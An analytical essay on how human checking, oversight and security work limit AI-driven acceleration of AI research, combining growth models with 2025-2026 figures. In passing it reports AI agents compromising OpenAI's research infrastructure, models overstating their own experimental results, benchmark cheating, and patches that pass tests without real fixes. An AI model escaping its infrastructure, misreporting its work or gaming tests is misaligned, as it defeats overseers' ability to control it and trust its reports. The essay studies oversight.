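- Some steps, such as training runs of three months or more, take a long time however many researchers there are.

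The new work that AI creates could fit under any of these headings. Coordinating agents is part of the first. AIs that check work use the same chips as AIs that do research, so they make computing power scarcer. Decisions that people keep for themselves are hard-to-automate tasks, and a safety test that runs for weeks is a slow step. But Chan and colleagues don't discuss oversight under any of the headings, and their equation counts all AI labour as research.

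Chan and colleagues instead treat oversight as something society could lose. As people do less of the research, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, and nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring robust monitoring of automated research, or limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Both measures would take labour or time away from research, but the paper doesn't estimate the slowdown.

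Their figures do show how little time people would have for each AI researcher. They estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million top researchers, if AI of that quality cost no more to run than today's. Even at the lowest number, a company with 2,000 human researchers would have 1,000 AI researchers per person, and each person could give each of them about 29 seconds in an eight-hour day. People could inspect only a small sample of the work, so the company would have to let AI do most of the checking or leave most of its AI researchers idle.

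Checking also affects how AI learns. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding came from letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeeded. Ord adds that this may not work where no program can rate the results. Efficiency could then rise without limit while AI still performed no better than people at some kinds of work. An acceleration measured in A would exaggerate AI's progress in the areas where its output is hardest for people to verify.

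### Research in several fields at once

Better software, better chips and more chips all increase AI labour, so the returns from the different feedback loops add up. If a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes software 0.7% better and chips 0.7% better, AI labour rises by about 1.4%. Together, the two improvements could sustain acceleration even though neither could alone.

Forethought applies this rule to three loops. It puts r at roughly 1.2 for software, 4 for chip design, and clearly above 1 for chip production once robots can build the factories. It gives software alone about a 50% chance of accelerating, software and chip design together about 75%, and all three about 90%. These figures leave out "any human bottlenecks like regulation or cultural constraints", and Forethought accepts that the true chances are lower.

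If r were 5.2 for software and chip design combined, less than 1% of AI labour would have to do research after a thousandfold increase, which would leave a great deal of labour available for checking. But loops that involve hardware are slower, because new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's 2026 paper extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector spills over into others, and AI is one part of an economy-wide feedback loop. Growth in this model can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Chan and colleagues specify that this means automating both software and hardware research. They call the result indirect evidence, because nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

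#### New human tasks in a model with bottlenecks

Tadepalli's model makes "quickly enough" precise for software research. It has a fixed list of research tasks, and the share that only people can do shrinks without ever reaching zero. Progress accelerates if two conditions hold:

1. AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise those tasks become the bottleneck, however efficient AI is at the others.
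2. The amount of AI labour that each chip provides grows quickly enough. Otherwise AI can do more kinds of task, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them.

Tadepalli estimates the return for the first condition from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If research tasks vary in length as much as those in a standard test, each doubling of that length lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1. The return for the second condition is only 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli declines to treat this figure as a probability because the data are so poor.

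Adding checking to this model affects the second return more easily than the first. If AI created new research tasks that only people could do, the human share would shrink more slowly, but AI would have to create about seven such tasks for every ten it took over before the first return fell to 1. A small fall in the second return would be enough to end the acceleration. The second condition could fail if AI did the checking and the share of computing power that checking needed rose even slowly as AI improved.

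So handing the checking to AI could threaten the acceleration more than keeping it with people. This result depends on the value of 1.07, and the published estimates behind it differ by a factor of ten. New human tasks would slow research while they lasted, even if progress eventually accelerated. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be a tighter limit than either condition.

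### Coordinating a million AI researchers

In the research equation, adding researchers always speeds up progress. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 4,000 times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right for very large numbers of researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them, and then repeat the process.

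Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Useful research effort equals the effort available, up to the amount that current "parallelization technology" can absorb, and raising that limit is itself a research problem. This technology includes every method of dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results, such as Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents.

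The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual results hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Translated roughly into Ord's equation, this case is close to the case of checking. If the ceiling rises as A^p, acceleration requires p to be larger than 1/r, which is two thirds in the earlier example. A ceiling that rose as the square root of A would have the same effect on the exponent as the third row of the first table. Agents that spend their time checking and agents that have nothing useful to do look the same in the equation.

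Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling. First, experiments and training runs include steps that must wait for earlier steps, and more chips can't shorten that wait. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI may be much better than people at this, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore raise the ceiling a lot in one jump.

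But copies of an AI also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together. A team of today's AI systems is less varied than a human team of the same size, though developers may be able to change that by training the systems differently.

Of all the AI research models, this one comes closest to counting coordination as work that AI creates, but it treats coordination as a limit on how many researchers can be useful rather than as work that takes up hours. In the model, researchers beyond that limit add nothing and don't slow the others down. In practice, they might send messages and make conflicting changes that others have to sort out, so adding agents could slow a project down.

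A project can use only so many AI agents before the extra ones mostly duplicate work, and nobody has measured how fast that limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would show where the limit is and whether better coordination tools raise it.

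### The time between generations

Checking can also slow research by making everyone wait. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". In the research equation, A improves continuously, which assumes that a better AI can start work as soon as someone thinks of it. In reality, a company has to build each new system before it can help with the next.

Ord shows that this changes the conditions for infinite growth. A can become infinite at a finite date only if it grows without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

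Even with a fixed generation time, A would grow faster than any exponential if each generation brought a larger percentage improvement than the one before. Ord thinks it plausible that each generation will instead improve on the last by roughly the same percentage. A's growth would then accelerate while generation times fell and hold at a high, steady rate once they reached their minimum. A would finally level off as AI approached its limits.

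A required test before each new system starts work would set such a minimum. If each generation doubles A, the first takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then ten doublings take about 12 months. With a two-week test after each generation, they take about 17 months, and with a three-month test, three and a half years.

After that, a two-week test still allows up to 26 doublings a year, a 67-million-fold increase, while a three-month test allows at most four, a 16-fold increase. Both tests rule out infinite growth, but only the three-month test keeps growth slow enough that people might be able to follow it.

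The test slows the loop only if it comes before the company uses the new AI in its own research. Chan and colleagues note that companies can use improved systems for research almost immediately, long before releasing them to the public. Tests before public release would then delay customers' access without slowing the loop. Independent evaluation before internal use, one of the policies the paper suggests considering, would slow it.

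Ord doesn't include testing in the model, but mentions enforced pauses, careful monitoring and limits on monthly gains as possible responses to the danger. Ord's reasons for a minimum generation time are technical. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, designing better ways to train one takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would also show how much of each cycle they spend on testing.

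### The AI 2027 forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how quickly AI would improve in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of the near future. The forecast starts when AI can do all of a leading company's coding and ends with AI that far surpasses the best people at every cognitive task. For each stage, it estimates how long the research would take if only people did it, then divides that time by how much AI speeds up the research. The median takeoff lasts about a year.

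The method has no separate term for review, safety testing or security. In principle, the multiplier should include them, because it compares a company's progress with AI to the progress it would make without AI. If researchers spent half their day correcting AI's code, the multiplier would be lower. But someone has to estimate that effect, and the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

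Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast allows for some human work and for waiting. They assume that AI makes coding about 100 times as fast but speeds up research as a whole only fivefold, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They also consider that AI may be slow to learn research because research is harder to evaluate than code. The difficulty of verification can therefore postpone a milestone, but the forecast has no separate term for the work of verification.

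The next table shows how the forecast's multipliers would change if people had to spend five days reviewing every piece of research that would have taken 100 days without AI, and if AI never shortened that review.

| Stage of AI | Multiplier in the forecast | Multiplier with review |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 11 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 19 |
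| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 20 |

At first the review makes little difference, because the research still takes 20 days. By the end the research takes about an hour but the review still takes five days, so no improvement in AI could raise the multiplier above 20.

Review would lengthen the takeoff substantially because the forecast includes so much research. Its median estimates for the three stages are 4, 19 and 95 years of human-only work, or 118 years in total. Five days of review for every 100 days of research would add about six years, so the takeoff would last roughly seven years instead of one. With one day of review per 100, it would last a little over two years. These figures are rough, since the 80% range for the last stage alone runs from 2.4 to a million years.

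If AI learned to do the review as fast as the research, nearly all of the delay would disappear. The result therefore depends on whether companies would wait for a human review that took a hundred times as long as the research. Competition would push them not to wait, though a law might require it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives, excludes such cases by assuming "no government or self-imposed slowdown".

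### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to these forecasts, simulates the timeline and the takeoff together. Its main inputs to research are coding labour, computing power for experiments, and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. They don't include review, safety testing or security. In the model, AI acquires the ability to judge results, but the amount of judging doesn't rise as AI produces more.

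The milestone definitions account for some of the work of checking AI output. An "Automated Coder" must be able to replace a company's entire coding staff. AI that wrote all the code but needed engineers to approve it would not qualify, so a need for review would delay the start of the takeoff. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" makes all human researchers obsolete. The model's final stage begins at that milestone, so it includes no human work that could slow it down.

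The newer model still predicts a slower takeoff than AI 2027 did. In AI 2027, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each would take 20% longer than the last if better research taste were the only source of improvement. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the others, growing supplies of computing power can keep progress going.

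The slowdown comes mainly from a new way of estimating how quickly AI's research taste improves, not from any allowance for checking. Lifland, one of the model's developers, then adjusted its results by judgement and put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from 43% in the simulations. He raised it mainly because AI might also automate chip research and the wider economy, and because companies could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

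A human review of each new system would lengthen the model's fast takeoffs by a larger proportion than its slow ones. If progress from the Automated Coder to superintelligence took ten years and 20 new systems, a month of review for each would add 20 months, or about 17%. If the same 20 systems would arrive within a year without reviews, the reviews would nearly triple the length of the takeoff.

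## How much checking, oversight and security work AI has created so far

Most growth and takeoff models have no term for the time people spend checking AI's work, and the few that have one don't specify its value. Since 2025, AI companies, researchers and open-source projects have published figures that could help estimate that value. Most of these figures come from software development, and they are usually counts of events, such as reviews or interventions, rather than hours.

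### How checking limits the speed-up

If AI does a job instantly and for free but a person must check the result, the job still takes as long as the check. If checking takes 20% of the time the job used to take, the gain is at most fivefold. A faster AI doesn't raise that limit, but halving the checking time raises it to tenfold.

Usually AI takes over only part of the work. Let p be the share it takes over, and c the checking time as a fraction of the time that share used to take. If the mix of tasks stays the same, the largest possible gain is:

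gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p × c)

| Share of work AI takes over | Checking takes 20% of the original time | Checking takes 10% | Checking takes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 times | 1.29 times | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 2.8 times | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 100% | 5 times | 10 times | 100 times |

If no checking is needed, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program speeds up overall when only part of it runs faster. Faster checking makes little difference while people still do most of the work themselves, but a large one once AI does nearly all of it.

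Rejected work raises c, as in Demirer and colleagues' model. If reviewing what was once an hour's work takes six minutes, but the reviewer accepts only one result in three, each accepted result requires an average of 18 minutes of review. Review then takes 30% of the original time instead of 10%, and the limit on the speedup falls from tenfold to about 3.3-fold.

### What AI companies report about their own work

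In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of this work at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. By May, AI was writing more than 80% of approved code, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI can therefore write most of a company's code while people still do, or closely supervise, about three quarters of its research and development.

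If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up more than that. It was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reporting on an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Either AI also saves a lot of time on work that people supervise closely, or other changes, such as more computing power, explain part of the doubling. Outsiders can't easily tell which. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

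About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of the production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development.

The 88% can't be used directly in a model, because a one-line instruction counts the same as a day of rewriting. If each of those changes took a person a tenth of the time it used to, and the other 12% took none, the gain would be about 11-fold, but it would be only 2.3-fold if each took half the time.

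The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported in late November that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The October finding may therefore already be out of date, although this is an executive's description rather than a measurement.

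#### Human attention per hour of AI work

GATE has no term for the human time that each digital worker needs. OpenAI's figures come closest to measuring it. In mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, they had run for less than one.

If the researchers had only supervised, they could have given each hour of agent time about 19 minutes of attention. The true figure must be lower, since researchers also plan, hold meetings and do their own work. Supervising each agent-hour for six minutes would take up 31% of their working time. At ten agent-workdays per human workday, it would take up all of their working time.

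But an hour of an agent's running time doesn't equal an hour of human work. The agent might write code that would take a person a week, or it might spend the whole hour pursuing a mistake.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took, but their length limits the speed-up. A six-hour task could be sped up at most 36-fold if people spent ten minutes intervening, and at most threefold if they spent two hours.

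AI has also removed some human support work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A model that counted the new work of supervising agents but not such savings would overstate how much work AI adds overall.

### How long code review takes

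Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review had become a constraint on the company's progress by June 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the problem as a case of Amdahl's law. After days of AI-assisted work produced one enormous pull request, Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, noticed that reviewing code and fitting it into the rest of the program had replaced writing it as the slow part of releasing software.

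Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied AI use and code review in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), using records from more than 10,000 developers. Heavy use of AI was associated with 98% more pull requests, pull requests that were 154% larger, and reviews that took 91% longer.

Multiplying these figures implies about five times as much code and 3.8 times as much total review time, so review time per line fell by about a quarter. This calculation is rough because part of the review time may be spent waiting for a reviewer, in which case the hours of work rose by less, and because teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in other ways.

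Some checking happens only after release, when something breaks, and review times don't include the hours people then spend on repairs. Google's 2024 DORA survey of software professionals estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, a measure of how often new releases cause failures that someone has to fix. In the 2025 survey, greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

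#### Trials with experienced developers

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025, with AI tools that are now far out of date. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

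Screen recordings showed that the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI's output. They also lost time writing instructions and waiting for replies, so checking alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

METR started a follow-up later in 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought the estimates were probably too low, because some developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks where AI would have helped most.

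#### Passing the tests is not enough

Code that passes automatic tests may still not be good enough to use, which limits how much human review the tests can replace. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026), whom Chan and colleagues cite, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The changes came from 2024 and 2025 models, so the share rejected may be lower now.

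More recently, Google engineers let an AI model work unattended for 11 hours on a program of about 205,000 lines with nearly 17,000 automatic tests. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) report that they accepted two of the model's optimizations and rejected four. The night's work was still worthwhile, because one part of the program became about 40% faster in long sessions.

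People can also decide to check less. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* argues that AI-written code is generally sloppier and that often nobody fully understands how it works, so the real speed-up is smaller than it looks. But the post adds that low reliability isn't catastrophic for much of AI research, where experiments tend to be small and self-contained. On this view, companies can safely leave much of their own research code unchecked.

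### Two large rewrites with one engineer in charge

Two software projects from 2026 would have been impossible if a person had needed to read every line carefully. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. To read that many lines in that time, the engineer would have had to read more than one line a second for 12 hours a day.

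GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

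GitHub's rewrite was therefore 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast in calendar time, so the work that AI didn't eliminate, including review, took 15% to 29% of the time such a rewrite used to take. The saving in working hours was probably larger, since one person did much of what a team used to do.

Google reported a similar result for a complex code migration, which people and AI agents finished six times as fast as would have been possible a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Checking and all the other work together therefore took at most 17% of the time the migration would have taken a year earlier.

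These rewrites are easier to check than most projects because they start from a working program. Engineers can run the old and new versions side by side and look for differences. A new product has no earlier version for comparison, and someone has to decide what it should do. The rewrites show how little human time checking can take when the correct answer already exists. A forecaster who applied the same c to all software would probably expect too much.

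### Papers that other people have to review

Scientific papers differ because the people who write them with AI are rarely the ones who check them. arXiv, the online archive where researchers post papers before publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier. arXiv staff report in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

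From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Total submissions can still rise under the limit if more people submit, and they did rise, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

If submissions double in two years, moderators have to cut the time they spend on each paper by 29% a year to keep their total hours constant. AI might help by screening out weak papers. But arXiv chose to ration submissions, which suggests that its moderators weren't speeding up enough.

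STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it.

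The video requirement moves some of the work of checking to authors. An author who doesn't understand a proof will find it hard to explain, and reviewers may be able to tell within minutes. Even with the new rules, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for recent conferences. Reviewers would need about twice as many hours to spend as long on each paper as before.

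The committee lets both authors and reviewers use AI, so people may not be working all of those hours. Computer-checked proofs could also spare reviewers from having to confirm that a result is correct, though someone still has to judge whether it is new and worth publishing.

#### Results that need to be run again

Reading a paper carefully may not be enough to check it if its summary of the results is wrong. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether two AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

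Anyone who relied on those write-ups would have given the AI too much credit. To find the error, a checker has to examine the data or repeat some of the experiments, which takes computing power as well as human time. A model that counts only the time a person spends reading would undercount this work.

In the natural sciences, the check may be a laboratory experiment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes validation as the new bottleneck in science now that AI agents can produce hypotheses quickly. As with drug trials, c is then close to 1 for the slowest part of the job, and the gain comes mainly from testing better ideas.

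### Finding and fixing security flaws

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software, but someone still has to confirm each one, write a fix and get users to install it. The first effect on many volunteer projects was a large number of false reports. curl, a free program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026, after a year in which fewer than 5% of the reports described real flaws, so volunteers had to read more than 20 reports, on average, to find one.

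Better models create a different burden, because more of what they find is real. When Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the Firefox browser in early 2026, it found 22 confirmed vulnerabilities in two weeks. While the researchers were validating and submitting the first one, the model found 50 more inputs that made the browser crash.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities found by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, were still unpatched. The company had hired security experts to check reports before passing them on. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of a sample of 198 reports, so AI could already do much of the sorting, though not yet all of the confirming and fixing.

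AI can increasingly write the fixes as well. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of detecting flaws and 71.0% on a separate test of patching them (O'Shei, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*). A hypothetical project that used to fix 100 flaws a year shows how these abilities might affect total human work. In this example, AI finds ten times as many flaws, and reviewing an AI-written patch takes a tenth of the time a person needs to write one.

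| Who fixes the flaws | Flaws found | Flaws people fix | AI patches people review | Human work (100 = before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| People fix everything AI finds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| AI patches 71% | 1,000 | 290 | 710 | 361 |
| AI patches everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the third row, human work per flaw falls by 64%, but total human work rises to 3.6 times its original level. Even if AI patched every flaw, reviewing its patches would take people as long as all the old repairs did. Total work would fall only if people could safely review the patches faster or leave some unreviewed.

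Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI agent has to find a flaw in a program, demonstrate it with a working example and write a patch. Some patches pass the benchmark's tests without being clean fixes, so people still need to review them.

Benchmarks also leave out the last step, installing the patch. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model, found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. After someone writes the patch, each hospital still has to install it without disrupting patient care.

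Some of the extra work may be temporary. Existing programs have a finite number of flaws, so reports should slow once defenders have fixed most of them. Google gave Argon to trusted defenders before other users (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). This gives them time to work through some of the backlog before attackers have the same tool. But AI is also writing new software faster than people ever did, and that software will have flaws too.

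### Staff and computing power for oversight

No AI company appears to publish the share of staff time spent overseeing AI systems. Anthropic's proposed measures include the oversight of AI agents, but they cover how well people can oversee the agents and intervene, not how many hours that work takes. Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations, which would add to the human work of oversight.

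Figures for computing power are nearly as scarce. Chan and colleagues call companies' reporting on AI research "incomplete and uneven". They want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to computing power for experiments and to computing power for running AI researchers. Even those figures wouldn't show spending on oversight separately, because an agent that monitors other agents would count as an AI researcher.

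The closest thing to a measurement of this work comes from an emergency at OpenAI. On 20 July 2026, the company shut down a service used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI reports that until 6 August, most of the computing power in its experiments with this kind of training on its new Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements.

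That was more than half of one research programme for two and a half weeks, and it is little evidence of what happens in ordinary months. A two-week pause once a year would use about 4% of the available training time. If every new model needed a pause, the effect would depend on how often new models arrived, as with the required tests between generations of AI.

Further restrictions followed on 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by another 59.2%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total allocated to all models fell by only about 2%.

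Security rules can therefore delay one AI model without leaving many chips idle. Whether they slow research overall depends on how useful the replacement experiments are, which allocation figures don't measure. A takeoff or growth model would overstate the slowdown if it treated all the restricted computing power as lost, and would understate it if it considered only total computing power.

### Whether checking is getting cheaper

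Checking per unit of AI work has probably fallen in software. At OpenAI, an hour of agent time could receive at most 19 minutes of human attention in August, down from more than an hour before June. The rewrites of Bun and of Copilot's agent software would have been impossible if people had reviewed every line as carefully as they used to. These examples don't show that the remaining checks catch as many mistakes as before.

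AI is also taking over some of the checking and steering. At OpenAI, technical help and monitoring training runs were among the uses of coding agents that grew most noticeably between January and August 2026, although high-level planning remained a minimal part of their work. The Next Web reports that in an Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

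Checkers may also have fewer mistakes to find in the output of newer models. O'Shei reports from Google's own figures that Gemini 4 Carbon made half as many unsupported claims as Argon, and that its successful attempts to cheat on one coding benchmark dropped to zero. Fewer mistakes save human time only if people check less. If a reviewer still has to read the whole report to find one false claim instead of two, c stays the same.

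The total amount of checking, however, has risen at arXiv and STOC unless reviewers have become much faster, and it seems to have risen in software teams too, judging by the Faros figures. People also use AI to do work they would otherwise have left undone. In a 2025 survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. That is about 37 extra tasks for every 100 they would have done anyway, and some of the extra tasks needed checking too.

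Who does the checking seems to matter. A company that reviews its own AI's code can run fewer agents when its reviewers fall behind, but arXiv's moderators and curl's volunteers can't control how much AI output other people send them. arXiv responded by limiting submissions, and curl stopped paying for reports. In such places, growth in AI output is a poor measure of how much of it becomes useful, because the checkers limit what they accept.

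The current figures may also be too favourable as a guide to later automation, because people first give AI the work that is easiest to check. In the same survey, Anthropic's engineers tended to delegate tasks that they could verify quickly or where mistakes would matter little. Most staff could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of expert interviews, also identifies hard-to-verify tasks as an area where AI lags.

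The average checking time could therefore rise even if AI became more reliable at every task. If checking takes 5% of the original time for the first half of the work AI takes over and 40% for the second half, the average rises from 5% to 22.5% by the time AI does all of it. A forecaster who measured only the first half would expect full automation to allow a 20-fold gain, but the limit would be about 4.4-fold.
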